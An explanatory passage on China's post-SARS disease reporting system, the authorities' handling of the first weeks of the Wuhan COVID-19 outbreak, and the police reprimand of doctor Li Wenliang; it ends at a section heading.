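Once the hospital had entered the card, every level up to the China CDC in Beijing could see the case. Each level can analyse its own data and all data from the levels below it (Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues, 2017, *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems*).

From 2008, an automated program also screened the entries for 33 of the 39 diseases that hospitals had to report. For rare and severe diseases, it checked each new entry against a fixed threshold in real time. For common ones, it checked daily for unusual numbers. For dengue fever, for example, it compared a county's numbers for the past seven days with its record over five years. When the numbers crossed the threshold, the program sent a text message to the county CDC, whose staff investigated and entered their findings. Experts at the China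 CDC met daily to discuss new signals and sent reports to the ministry.

The network grew quickly, and by the end of 2006 it connected every CDC, 95 percent of medical institutions at county level and above, and 70 percent of rural health centres, according to *Early Warning of Infectious Diseases in Hospitals*. Doctors were soon reporting about five million cases a year. Estimates of how many cases went unreported differ widely. *How to select a proper early warning threshold*, which describes monthly inspections by local CDC staff, puts the share far below 0.8 percent nationally. Evaluations between 2005 and 2015 found that hospitals had failed to report between 4 and 23 percent of cases. Even with 23 percent of cases unreported, the network can reveal most outbreaks of a known disease.

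The automated alerts added less protection than they might seem to. *Evaluation of the Performance of a Dengue Outbreak Detection Tool for China* found that the program detected every reported outbreak of dengue, but notes that it would miss an outbreak if nobody entered the cases. The program also produced many false alarms, according to *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms*, and these took up county staff's time. The text messages went to the county, so local government employees still made the first check on a suspicious pattern.

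Local officials had a larger role when a hospital reported a suspected emergency, such as a cluster of unexplained illness, than when it reported a single case of a listed disease. The hospital still had two hours to report the emergency online, but the information entered the national database only after a body chosen by the local health department had reviewed it. The department then sent experts to investigate. If they confirmed an emergency, the department had two hours to tell its own government and the health department one level up. The State Council's regulation also required a direct report to the national ministry, but this article of the ministry's rules omitted that step.

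### A separate channel for unexplained pneumonia

In 2004, the ministry set up a separate channel for reporting pneumonia of unknown cause, to catch the next SARS before anyone had identified it. A patient qualified if they had a fever and signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, had not improved after three to five days of antibiotics, and doctors had no other explanation for the illness. Blood tests also had to show a normal or low white blood cell count, or a low count of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. A single entry was enough to trigger an automated alert and a field investigation.

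But an entry needed three approvals inside the hospital. If the doctor's supervisor agreed, the case went to the head of the department, who decided whether to refer it to a committee of specialists. The committee decided whether to report it. This procedure filtered out ordinary pneumonia, which is very common, but it gave senior staff three chances to stop a report.

A separate national plan, *群体性不明原因疾病应急处置方案*, covered clusters of any unexplained disease. It defined a cluster as three or more patients with the same symptoms in one place, usually within two weeks. Hospital experts also had to have failed to diagnose the illness, and it had to have caused severe cases or deaths. A cluster received the highest emergency grade if it involved at least two provinces and was likely to spread, or if the national ministry gave it that grade. A new disease in a single city would therefore usually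 start at a lower grade.

### What the reforms left alone

The local CDCs that ran much of this system still answered to local governments. The 2004 law requires hospitals and CDCs to report according to "the principle of territorial control". *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) describes the reporting system as a technocratic solution inside a fragmented state.

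The way health services were funded reinforced this dependence. The market reforms of the 1980s left provinces and counties to pay for most of their own health services, according to Hipgrave's *Communicable disease control in China* (2011). Public health's share of the health budget fell from 15–18 percent in the 1970s to 10.6 percent by 1995. Central spending rose after SARS, but in 2011 Hipgrave still listed decentralised funding and uneven reporting as major problems.

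*中国传染病防控预警机制探究*, a later study by Hua, Cai and two other Chinese scholars, explains why penalties did not solve the problem. In their model, an outbreak also harms places other than where it starts, but the local government suffers politically for reporting it. Legal penalties can correct this if they are clear and heavy enough, but serious outbreaks are rare, which weakens the deterrent. The study recommends moving control of the warning system from local governments to the central government. The reforms had changed some incentives by making disease reporting an indicator in evaluations of local governments. However, according to *Infectious Diseases, Urbanization and Climate Change*, doctors still gained no direct benefit from reporting.

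The ministry also kept its authority to announce outbreaks. Under both the regulation and the 2004 law, it informs the public and may authorise provinces to do so. Neither text gives that power to cities, where an outbreak is likely to be noticed first. The law requires announcements to be prompt and accurate, and lets provinces publish regular figures in normal times. It also requires provincial governments to issue early warnings, and a warning about an outbreak is hard to distinguish from an announcement of one.

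The reforms did not loosen control of the media. Under the law, news organisations are to publicise disease prevention free of charge, but the article on announcing outbreaks gives them no right to report one. The regulation also lets the police punish people who disturb social order by spreading rumours during an emergency, as the police had done during SARS. This provision makes no exception for someone who raises an alarm in good faith and turns out to be partly wrong. Doctors therefore had to report a strange pneumonia to the authorities but risked punishment if they warned anyone else.

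These texts barely covered international notification. The ministry's reporting rules left exchanges with Hong Kong, other countries and the WHO to separate rules. However, the WHO's International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, require each country to have an office that notifies the WHO of events that may become international emergencies. China put its office in the health ministry.

### Fuyang in 2008 and bird flu in 2013

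In March 2008, a large outbreak of hand, foot and mouth disease began in Fuyang, a city in Anhui province. The disease is common in young children and usually mild, but enterovirus 71, the virus that caused this outbreak, can kill. *Detecting spatial-temporal cluster of hand foot and mouth disease in Beijing, China* reports 6,049 cases in the city, including 353 severe cases and 22 deaths.

The disease was not on the legal list, so hospitals had no duty to report individual cases. The government added it to Class C on 2 May, according to *The Persistent Circulation of Enterovirus 71 in People's Republic of China*. Doctors then had 24 hours to enter each case. By the end of the year, they had reported 488,955 cases and 126 deaths nationwide.

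The duty to report individual cases came more than a month after the Fuyang outbreak began. That was slow, though faster than the five months SARS had taken to reach the list. People often cite Fuyang as a delayed disclosure in the months before the Beijing Olympics, but the dates do not show that local officials hid the outbreak or that the Games influenced anyone. The disease's absence from the list would not excuse a hospital for failing to report a group of sick children, because the 2003 regulation already required hospitals to report outbreaks and unexplained clusters of any disease.

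Public reporting was better during the H7N9 bird flu outbreak of 2013 than during SARS. In March 2003, the authorities had barred the Chinese media from reporting the WHO's first global warning about SARS. By 7 April 2013, Beijing Review was running a special section called "Tracking H7N9 Bird Flu", which included its account of the lessons of SARS. But hospitals were inconsistent in reporting unexplained pneumonia to the authorities during the first H7N9 outbreak, according to *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019). The authorities responded by letting doctors report cases without the expert committee's approval.

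Doctors entered 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the previous ten years. Part of the increase must have come from doctors being more alert because they knew a new virus was circulating, but its scale suggests that the internal approvals had kept many cases from being reported. The reports soon strained laboratories and investigators, so the authorities restored the old procedure, and reporting fell again.

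Xiang and colleagues, most of whom worked for the China CDC or local CDCs, then measured how many cases of unexplained pneumonia hospitals were not reporting to the national system. For three months in 2016, trained officers in two Anhui hospitals, one of them in Fuyang, reviewed the records of 2,619 patients admitted with acute respiratory infections. They found 335 who met the definition of unexplained pneumonia. The hospitals had not reported any of them.

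The researchers found little sign of deliberate concealment. In 76 percent of the interviews about these patients, the doctor did not know the channel existed, and in 53 percent the doctor did not understand the definition. National training had stopped in 2008. One patient's case passed all the approvals and reached the local CDC, but it never entered the national system because the patient tested negative for influenza. That result should not have excluded the case, because the channel was meant to find diseases that existing tests would miss.

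Two hospitals cannot represent the whole country, and neither was facing a dangerous new virus at the time. Xiang and colleagues also estimate that if every hospital in China had followed the definition, they would have reported hundreds of thousands of cases a year, far more than laboratories could test. The channel had detected several new strains of bird flu in people, but it depended on a doctor who knew about it, suspected something unusual and could persuade several senior colleagues.

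### The confidence of 2019

Xi Jinping warned officials in January 2018 to stay vigilant against major infectious diseases such as SARS. Soon afterwards, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress inspected how eight provinces and regions were applying the infectious diseases law. According to Yang, the committee's report acknowledged progress but found weak local centers for disease control, inadequate and unstable funding, outdated legal provisions and poor coordination between departments. China's legislature had identified several of the system's main weaknesses more than a year before the outbreak in Wuhan.

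The National Health Commission held a national emergency exercise in July 2019 that simulated an imported infection with a novel coronavirus. Participants practised reporting, moving patients, tracing the source, testing and communicating the risk to the public. Hubei province ran its own exercises before the Military World Games, simulating an imported case of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another disease caused by a coronavirus.

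The exercises prepared staff for the right family of viruses, but both scenarios began with a disease arriving from abroad. Local officials have less to fear from reporting an imported infection than from announcing that a new disease has emerged in their own city. The exercises also tested whether people knew the procedure, but reporting simulated cases carries no risk to anyone's career.

In the spring of 2019, Gao Fu, the director of the China CDC, said he was "very confident" that "SARS-like events" would not happen again in China, because the country had a well-established surveillance system. The pilot in Anhui had begun almost three years earlier, and China CDC researchers published its results that September. Gao learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from social media on 30 December 2019.

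## What was known and what was announced in Wuhan before the lockdown?

By the time Gao saw the posts, a doctor in Wuhan had been reporting unusual pneumonias for three days, and at least two commercial laboratories had found a coronavirus similar to the one that causes SARS. From then until the lockdown of 23 January 2020, officials and scientists usually knew more than the public, though their knowledge was incomplete and sometimes wrong. Public notices and official timelines show what the authorities announced, but the evidence of what they knew privately is weaker because much of it comes from leaked documents and anonymous interviews.

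### The first reports

Zhang Jixian, who headed respiratory medicine at a provincial hospital near Wuhan's Huanan seafood market, is officially credited with raising the alarm. Sources date her report to either 27 or 29 December because she made more than one. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), a chronology for the US Congress, records that on 27 December she told her superiors about three members of one family with pneumonia of unknown cause. Her hospital then informed the district CDC. By 29 December she had reported seven patients. State media date the first alarm to 27 December, as in 21ST's *武汉最初7例会诊记录首次曝光!* (2020). Hubei's later award to her cites the 29th, according to political scientist Dali Yang's article for Good Authority, *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020).

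Zhang thought it unlikely that the three relatives would have fallen ill together unless the disease was infectious. Yang said in an interview with Peaple (2024), published as *Dali Yang*, that none of the three had been exposed to the market. But *Epidemiology of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* cites a study in which the first four cases that hospitals found through surveillance all date from 29 December and had links to the market. These were probably the other four of Zhang's seven patients. If so, the surveillance record had already left out the family's cases, which were the earliest evidence of spread between people.

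Laboratories were identifying the cause at the same time. On 24 December, Wuhan Central Hospital took fluid from the lungs of a 65-year-old deliveryman at the market and sent it to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in Guangzhou. The company had most of the virus's genome by 27 December, according to Caixin's *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020). It telephoned the hospital that day instead of sending the usual written results. Its executives then travelled to Wuhan to discuss the findings with hospital and disease control officials. By 29 December a larger company, BGI, had sequenced a virus from another patient and found it about 80 percent similar to the SARS virus. A third company wrongly identified the virus as SARS, and Li Wenliang and other doctors passed that result to colleagues on 30 December.

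### The notices of 30 December

At 3:10 that afternoon, the Wuhan health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia cases of unknown cause connected with the market. Hospitals had until 4 p.m. to email the commission their figures for the past week. Someone put the notice online within 12 minutes. A second notice, at 6:50 p.m., told hospitals how to manage these patients and to report new ones to their district CDC and the city commission. It leaked within ten minutes. City officials confirmed to journalists the next morning that the leaked notices were genuine, and a later investigation by China's supervisory agency established the times.

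Hospitals should also have reported the cases directly to the national CDC, but The Japan Times (2020) found that they did not. Gao said he first saw posts about the disease at 11 p.m., according to Asia Times. He called the head of the Wuhan CDC, learned that the number of patients was well above the threshold for reporting, and alerted the National Health Commission. That night the commission ordered a team of experts to leave for Wuhan in the morning. According to the Congressional Research Service, the city itself reported the outbreak to Beijing on 31 December, so the commission probably heard about it from Gao first.

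Provincial and city investigators had already examined the cases, and by 30 December they knew of a family with several infected members, but they concluded that there were no clusters. Yang argues that the authorities in Wuhan and Hubei knew the disease resembled SARS and at first tried to manage it locally. A deputy director of the China CDC later conceded that the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously".

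Technical faults explain little of this. CNN's *The Wuhan files* (2020), based on 117 pages of leaked documents from the Hubei CDC, describes an audit that found the network slow to log into and its procedures cumbersome. Slow software could delay an entry by hours, but Yang told Peaple that nobody used the system for the initial reports. The government has not explained what happened to the separate channel for unexplained pneumonia. Its official account of the epidemic, published in June 2020, does not mention it, according to Echowall.

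### The first announcement and the closing of the market

The leaks probably hastened the first public announcement. The Chinese financial news site Yicai published a story about the notices at 10:16 a.m. on 31 December. Just before 1 p.m., a translation appeared on ProMED, an American service that circulates early news of outbreaks to health professionals. The Wuhan health commission issued its first public statement at 1:38 p.m., reporting 27 cases connected with the market, seven of them serious. The city denied that the illness was potentially contagious.

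The WHO also heard of the outbreak from ProMED, according to its emergencies chief, Michael Ryan. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an outbreak and answer a request for verification within 24 hours. The WHO made its request on 1 January, and China answered on 3 January, reporting 44 cases and no deaths. China's official timeline also dates its regular reports to the WHO from that day. In its first formal statement, the WHO added to the confusion by saying that its China office "was informed" on 31 December, without naming who had informed it. The available evidence suggests that China confirmed the outbreak only when asked.

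Officials closed the market before dawn on 1 January. Workers had been spraying disinfectant there at night since at least 30 December. China CDC staff collected 515 samples there that morning but apparently none from animals, and Gao complained to an American colleague that all the animals had gone, according to ABC News' *Toxic*. The same day, Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak.

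People in Wuhan had nevertheless learned more in a week than people in Guangdong had learned in the first two months of SARS. Dotson (2020) wrote on 17 January, in *The State Response to a Mystery Viral Outbreak in Central China*, that the authorities had been far more forthcoming than in 2003. That was a fair judgement based on the public record, which was all he had to go on.

Officials closed the market because they believed animals there were infecting people, as animals had in the SARS outbreak. If they were right, new cases among people who had not been to the market should have been rare, and the outbreak should soon have ended.

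### How the case definition hid spread between people

Officials could not test this belief properly because of the way they counted patients. A case definition is the set of conditions a patient must meet to be counted. Wuhan did not publish its definition, but *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2020) describes it as epidemiologists in Hong Kong understood it. The clinical conditions, including signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, were almost the same as those for the channel set up in 2004. A patient also needed a known exposure and a sample that tested positive for the new virus, with confirmation by whole genome sequencing.

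Accounts of the exposure rule differ. Wu and colleagues understood it to require either a recent visit to Wuhan or direct or indirect exposure to any wet market in the city. Doctors in Wuhan described a stricter rule to Caixin, whose *Why Thousands of Covid-19 Cases May Have Been Missed in Wuhan* (2020) reports that the city required contact with the Huanan market. Hospitals may have received different versions. In 杨海's *白皮手册与绿皮手册* (2020), the head of an emergency department recalls that hospital leaders announced the reporting standard orally at a meeting after the New Year holiday. The first national criteria did not appear until 16 January.

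Suppose a stallholder caught the virus at the market and infected his wife, who had never been there. Under the stricter rule, officials would count him but not her. However many relatives, nurses and neighbours then fell ill, the figures would include only people with a link to the market, and experts studying the figures would find no sign that the disease spread from person to person.

In early January, a psychiatric and general hospital 200 metres from the market found infections among its staff and inpatients but did not report them because those infected had no history of contact with the market, according to *失去的机会* (吴靖 and 王晨, 2020). Spread between patients and staff on a ward is strong evidence of contagion, but the requirement for market contact kept these cases out of the count.

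The rule did not exclude everyone without market exposure, since about a dozen of the first 41 confirmed patients, or 30 percent, had none. But the figures were skewed enough to mislead careful researchers. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak with an R₀ below 1 dies out. If the market was the only animal source, 70 percent of the patients caught the virus there and the other 30 percent caught it from someone else, so each patient had infected about 0.3 others on average. Officials thought only one of the 41 had caught the virus from another person, and a second calculation based on that count gave 1/41, or about 0.02. Both estimates implied that the outbreak would soon die out.

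Wu and colleagues published these estimates on 23 January and warned that officials might have looked mainly for cases linked to the market. By then, they had concluded from newer data that sustained spread between people was increasingly likely.

The other conditions excluded more patients. Someone with a cough but no pneumonia did not qualify, so the city could have missed mild infections when it claimed on 11 January to have found none among more than 700 close contacts. The requirement for sequencing caused further delay. Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press investigations, reports that provincial CDC staff had to send samples to designated laboratories in Beijing, or their cases would not count in the national total. According to the documents leaked to CNN, an audit on 10 January also found that the SARS test kits then used for diagnosis regularly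 missed infections.

Yang told Peaple that some experts wanted to keep the definition narrow because they feared a flood of suspected cases in the flu season. The Hubei CDC documents record an unusually large flu outbreak in early December. But Yang notes that laboratories could have tested patients without a link to the market while numbers were still small. Even a few dozen such tests might have shown that the definition was wrong.

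### The official count during the meetings

The Wuhan health commission published the following totals, according to the Congressional Research Service:

| Date of notice | Cases announced in Wuhan | Political meetings in the city |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 27 | None |
| 3 January | 44 | None |
| 5 January | 59 | None |
| 6–10 January | No notices | City two sessions |
| 11 January | 41, and the first death | Provincial two sessions open |
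| 12–16 January | 41, with no new cases | Provincial two sessions |
| 17 January | 45 | Provincial two sessions close |
| 19 January | 62 | None |
| 20 January | 198 | None |

The count fell from 59 to 41 because the first figure covered patients with unexplained pneumonia and the second only those with a laboratory diagnosis of the new virus, so the fall did not mean that the outbreak was shrinking. In its notice of 11 January, the city also said it had found no new infections since 3 January, no evidence of spread between people and no infections among health workers.

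Doctors in Wuhan knew otherwise. The Japan Times, drawing on Chinese press reports and its own interviews, found that fever wards were filling up and staff were falling ill at several hospitals. Zhongnan Hospital sent provincial leaders three reports warning that the disease was highly infectious. At Wuhan Union Hospital, a man who had brain surgery on 7 January later turned out to have infected 14 medical workers. A second team of experts from Beijing, sent on 8 January, visited hospitals where staff were ill, but local officials left those infections out of the figures they gave the team.

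The national figures were just as misleading. Kang obtained internal China CDC bulletins that listed no new cases from 5 to 17 January, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals across the country. In Shenzhen, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung had confirmed the virus in six members of one family by 12 January. He said he told the CDC "of all levels", including Beijing, about these cases, but the bulletins omit them. Kang could not establish whether local officials had failed to report cases or national officials had failed to record them.

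The apparent lull in new cases, together with an unusual protein on the virus's surface, misled some China CDC staff in Beijing into thinking the virus did not spread easily, an employee told the Associated Press. Others were already worried. On 6 January the agency raised its internal emergency level to the second highest, but it kept this from many of its own staff and had no authority to warn the public. Two days later, Gao became emotional on a call with his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, and said that the virus was passing between people and had infected medical workers. The evidence for this call is indirect, as The Japan Times relied on two people familiar with Redfield's account.

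The media could not correct the figures. *瘟疫下中共宣传指令的时间线* compiles what appear to be leaked propaganda orders. One, dated 2 January, told news outlets to rely on official information about the pneumonia, and another, dated 4 January, barred them from linking it to SARS. The origin of these texts is unclear, but they fit Yang's observation that officials avoided any public mention of SARS.

### Control of the samples and the genome

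Health authorities also took control of the laboratory evidence. An employee of a genomics company told Caixin that an official of the Hubei health commission called on 1 January and ordered the company to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. This anonymous employee is the only person who has described the call. The evidence for a national order on 3 January is much stronger, because Caixin and the Associated Press both saw the document, and U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* published the full text, obtained through a lawsuit against the US State Department.

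The National Health Commission's order required laboratories that already held samples to hand them over to designated institutions or destroy them on the spot, and forbade anyone to release information about the disease without permission. The commission gave biosafety as the reason, and its officials later said they had also wanted four state laboratories to check one another's results. These are reasonable grounds for restricting who may handle a dangerous virus, but not for banning publication of its genome, which cannot infect anyone.

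Three state laboratories had the complete genome by 5 January. The Wuhan Institute of Virology finished on 2 January and the China CDC on 3 January. The China CDC's own experts published that second date in a medical journal that March, so it does not depend on a leak. China's official timeline gives 7 January.

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, also completed a sequence on 5 January. His centre warned the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the respiratory tract, and it recommended precautions in public places. On the same day, the Wuhan health commission told the public that it had found no clear evidence of spread between people. State media did not name a new coronavirus as the cause until 9 January, the day after the Wall Street Journal reported the discovery.

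On the morning of 11 January, Zhang was on a plane about to leave for Beijing when his research partner in Australia, Edward Holmes, phoned and urged him to release the sequence. Zhang agreed in less than a minute, and Holmes posted it on a public website for virologists. The state laboratories then published their own sequences, on 11 January according to the Congressional Research Service and on 12 January according to Kang. The day after Holmes's post, the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" without giving a reason.

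Some scientists consider a wait of this length defensible, because a mistake like the chlamydia theory of 2003 would have damaged public trust. But several laboratories had reached the same result by 5 January, so the risk of error was already small. According to Kang's sources, another reason for the delay was that China CDC researchers wanted to publish first.

Meanwhile, the WHO was struggling to get details about patients. In recordings of its internal meetings obtained by the Associated Press, its representative in China, Gauden Galea, complained that Beijing was giving the WHO information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV". Ryan compared the situation with SARS and said that China was supplying the minimum that international law required. In public, the WHO praised China's openness, apparently hoping to get more data. The WHO declined to answer questions about the recordings without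 hearing them, and the Associated Press withheld them to protect its sources.

### The case in Thailand and the teleconference of 14 January

The first case abroad was harder for Beijing to overlook. On 8 January, airport officials in Thailand stopped a traveller from Wuhan who had a fever. Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, a virologist in Bangkok, had part of the virus's genome by the next day but could not prove it was the Wuhan virus, because China had published nothing to compare it with. Zhang's sequence matched hers exactly, and Thailand announced the case on 13 January. According to Wu and colleagues, the patient had visited a wet market in Wuhan, but not the Huanan market, which had been closed for a week when she flew.

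The next day the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. He called the outbreak "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003", said that clusters of cases suggested possible spread between people, and told every locality to prepare for a pandemic. This account of his remarks comes from a leaked memo that Kang obtained from an anonymous medical source and checked with two other people. The commission confirmed that it had called the teleconference, and said it did so because of the Thai case and the coming holiday travel. It had published an edited notice of the meeting in February.

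Health authorities then acted quickly and mostly in secret. On 15 January the China CDC moved to its highest internal emergency level. The commission sent health officials 63 pages of instructions, marked not for public disclosure, on finding suspected cases, opening fever clinics and protecting staff. It also told officials in Hubei to check temperatures at transport hubs and reduce large gatherings.

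The authorities' private and public statements about contagion differed less than this secrecy suggests. According to The Japan Times, the 63 pages still contained the claim that there was no clear proof of spread between people. On 15 January, the Wuhan health commission publicly acknowledged that it could not rule out limited spread, though it called the risk of sustained spread low. Li Qun, who ran the China CDC's emergency centre, gave state television the same assessment that day. He was also put in charge that day of preparing plans for the top-level emergency, in case the danger was greater than the public had been told.

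How much Xi Jinping knew by then is uncertain. He later said he had given instructions on the outbreak at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on 7 January. The Party published this claim in mid-February, but state media reports published in January about the meeting do not mention the disease. The leaked memo partly supports his claim, since it describes the teleconference as a way to convey instructions from Xi and other leaders, but it does not record what the instructions were.

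After the teleconference, the authorities relaxed the rules for confirming cases and began distributing test kits. Wuhan announced four new cases on 17 January, the day after the first national criteria appeared. The provincial sessions also closed on the 17th, so the dates alone do not show which change made the count rise.

### From the banquet to the lockdown

On 18 January, a Wuhan neighbourhood of more than 40,000 households held its annual Lunar New Year banquet, four days after Beijing had told Hubei to cut back on large gatherings. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later said the city had allowed the banquet because it believed spread between people was limited. The official figures, which depended on the case definition, supported that belief.

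A third team of experts arrived in Wuhan that evening, led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work during SARS. Doctors elsewhere had pressed for another investigation. Zhong knew about the infected family in Shenzhen, and Li Lanjuan, a former health chief of Zhejiang province, had called Ma after hearing that medical staff in Wuhan were ill. According to a book written with Zhong's cooperation, he drafted a report during the train journey in which he wrote that the virus was certainly spreading between people. When local officials insisted the next day that the outbreak was manageable, another member of the team told them it was their "last chance to tell the truth". One official then admitted that 15 medical workers at Wuhan Union Hospital had probably caught the disease. The book flatters Zhong, and its dialogue may be polished, but the Wuhan health commission announced the same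 number of infected medical workers on 21 January.

Zhong's team briefed China's cabinet on the morning of 20 January. That evening he confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected medical staff. State media published an order from Xi to release information promptly, and the National Health Commission added the disease to Class B of the legal list of infectious diseases, which allowed compulsory isolation. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, first mentioned the outbreak on 21 January.

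By 23 January, China had confirmed 571 cases. At 2 a.m. that day, the Wuhan authorities announced that public transport would stop at 10 a.m. and that residents could not leave the city without a special reason.

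## Why was Li Wenliang reprimanded, and what did the inquiry find?

In early January 2020, the police made Li Wenliang, a 34-year-old eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, sign a letter of reprimand for telling former classmates about the outbreak of a new virus. Much of what he told them came from another doctor at the hospital, whom he had never met. Li caught the virus himself, and doctors at the hospital moved him into intensive care at about 3:30 a.m. on 23 January, an hour and a half after the authorities announced the lockdown.

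### From a laboratory report to a private chat

Ai Fen, who ran the hospital's emergency department, later told her story to People, a magazine owned by the People's Daily group. Science Integrity Digest (2020) published the interview in English. Just after 4 p.m. on 30 December, a colleague showed her a laboratory report that listed "SARS coronavirus" and described the disease it causes as highly contagious. She called the hospital's public health and infection departments, and stopped the head of respiratory medicine as he passed her door.

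She shared the report only after that, circling the result in red and sending a photograph of it to former classmates and the doctors in her department. At midday she had also sent a friend at another hospital an 11-second video of a patient's lung scan. By evening, doctors across Wuhan were forwarding the circled report.

Li received the news from a colleague at about 5:30 p.m. The official inquiry (Xinhua, 2020) found that at 5:43 p.m. he told a WeChat group of former university classmates that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS from the Huanan market, and that the patients were in isolation in his hospital's emergency department. He attached an image of the laboratory result and an 11-second video of a lung scan. At 6:42 p.m. he added that, according to the latest news, a coronavirus infection had been confirmed and the virus was still being typed. He asked the group not to pass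 this on, but to tell their families to take precautions.

Li was right about the coronavirus, the link to the market and the need for precautions. He was wrong that the disease was SARS, but the mistake came from the laboratory, which had marked the SARS virus as detected with "high confidence". His second message was accurate, though it did not withdraw the word SARS.

Jiang Yanyong sent his letter about SARS to two television stations in 2003, whereas Li asked his classmates to keep his message to themselves. Someone took screenshots anyway, and they spread online alongside the two leaked notices from the city health commission.

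### What the hospital did

At 10:20 that night, according to Ai, the hospital passed on an instruction from the city health commission. Staff were not to release information about the pneumonia, and the authorities would hold people responsible if a leak caused panic. A second warning followed about an hour later.

Hospital leaders questioned Li the next morning, and he told them he had forwarded the messages to warn his classmates. They then had him write a statement reflecting on what he had done. The inquiry found that the hospital had not penalised him and that he had kept his licence and his normal shifts. However, Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020) counts him among doctors punished by their employers. A compulsory written statement is not a formal penalty, but an employee would almost certainly see it as a reprimand.

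Ai was treated more harshly. On 2 January, the hospital's disciplinary office accused her of spreading rumours and said that she had embarrassed its leaders at outside meetings. It ordered her to tell her department's 200 or so staff, one by one and not in writing, to say nothing about the disease, even to their husbands. Ai told her own husband about the reprimand only after Zhong Nanshan's television announcement of 20 January.

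She still made her staff wear masks from 1 January. When some doctors asked to wear isolation gowns, the hospital refused for fear of causing panic, so she had them wear the gowns under their white coats. On 11 January she reported that one of her nurses had the infection. After an emergency meeting, the hospital had the nurse's diagnosis reworded from suspected viral pneumonia to "scattered infection" of the lungs. The same day, the city announced that no health workers had fallen ill.

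Ai believed that silence had led to deaths in departments where staff saw no obvious danger. Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor ‘Inappropriate,’ Investigator Says* (2020) reports that more than 230 of the hospital's 4,000 medical staff caught the disease, the highest rate of any hospital in Wuhan, and partly blames officials who restricted information. The figures only partly support Ai. She thought her own department had suffered less because it took precautions, but ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*, another translation of the interview, says that 40 of its employees fell ill, a much higher share than in the hospital as a whole, though emergency staff were also far more exposed. The deaths fit her argument better, since three of the four staff who had died by 9 March were eye doctors and the other was a breast surgeon.

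Her account is one person's recollection, given two months after the events. Censors deleted the interview soon after it appeared, and readers reposted it in Morse code, emoji and ancient Chinese script to get it past the filters.

### The letter of reprimand

The police dealt with Li separately. At about 1:30 p.m. on 3 January, a police station in Wuhan's Wuchang district contacted him, and he went there with a colleague. The station's deputy head had assigned an officer named Hu, who normally did office work, to talk to him alongside an auxiliary officer. Li said it had been wrong to send messages about SARS and that he would be careful in future. He left about an hour later with a copy of the letter he had signed.

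The letter, which Human Rights in China translated in full, accuses Li of making "untrue statements" about seven cases of SARS and does not mention his second, accurate message. It says his behaviour "seriously disrupts social order" and breaks the law on public security penalties, which lets the police punish minor offences without a trial. Li had to answer two printed questions by hand and press his fingerprint over each reply. The first asked whether he could stop his illegal behaviour, and he wrote that he could. The second came with a threat of punishment if he was stubborn and did not repent, and he wrote that he understood.

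The legal basis for the letter was weak. The letter cited no specific article, but the Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020) identifies the relevant one as article 25, which bans intentionally disturbing public order by spreading rumours and allows up to ten days' detention, a fine or both. A Chinese law professor argued that Li's alert, though not exactly accurate, was not a rumour, and that he had not intended to spread one. The law also gives the police no general power to reprimand people. They can issue a formal warning, but only through a set procedure that ends in a written decision.

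The Wuhan police reportedly replied that they had not penalised anyone and had only "educated and criticized" eight people whose acts were "especially minor". That is hard to reconcile with a letter accusing Li of seriously disrupting social order. China's supreme court also appears to have held in other cases that a police reprimand is not a penalty and so cannot be challenged in court. The police could therefore threaten someone in writing without giving them any way to appeal.

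The police took up Li's message to a group of old classmates because, according to the inquiry, they were investigating online posts about SARS as part of the city's arrangements for controlling the unexplained pneumonia. They judged his warning partly against the health commission's first public notice, which understated the danger. The China CDC finished sequencing the new virus on the day Li signed the reprimand, though nothing suggests that the officers at the station knew.

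### The eight "rumour-mongers"

Two days before Li signed the letter, the Wuhan police announced that they had summoned eight people for posting and forwarding false information without verifying it. State television broadcast the announcement nationwide.

Many accounts say the eight were doctors and that Li was one of them. But the police did not name them, and Li's reprimand letter is dated two days after the announcement. Either the police had already dealt with him in a way the inquiry did not record, or he was not one of the eight. Ai was not in the group, since only her hospital had reprimanded her.

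The announcement did not say what the rumours were, so anyone in Wuhan who had forwarded a test result or a scan could wonder whether they were next. On 17 January, Dotson warned that people with relevant information might stay silent for fear of such charges. That inference is reasonable, but the direct evidence is about the effect of the hospital's own sanctions. Ai recalled that after her reprimand her colleagues' morale collapsed and they kept asking her questions she could not answer.

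Members of the public, who had less to lose, were more outspoken. Global Voices' *In preparation for the Lunar New Year mass migration* (2020) quotes an internet user who asked how people could be blamed for spreading rumours when the authorities had explained nothing.

In late January, a supreme court judge, Tang Xinghua, also published a critical commentary through the court's official media account. He argued that the public might have been better off believing the "rumour", because fear of SARS would have led them to wear masks, disinfect and avoid the market. In Quartz's translation, he wrote that the authorities should tolerate false information if it is "basically true", its authors are not malicious and it does no serious harm.

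Li's letter stood for another seven weeks after the commentary, which was not a ruling. Guobin Yang, a scholar of Chinese media quoted in Penn Today's *How the coronavirus has tested China’s system of information control*, pointed out that the police could still decide what counted as a rumour.

### Li's illness and death

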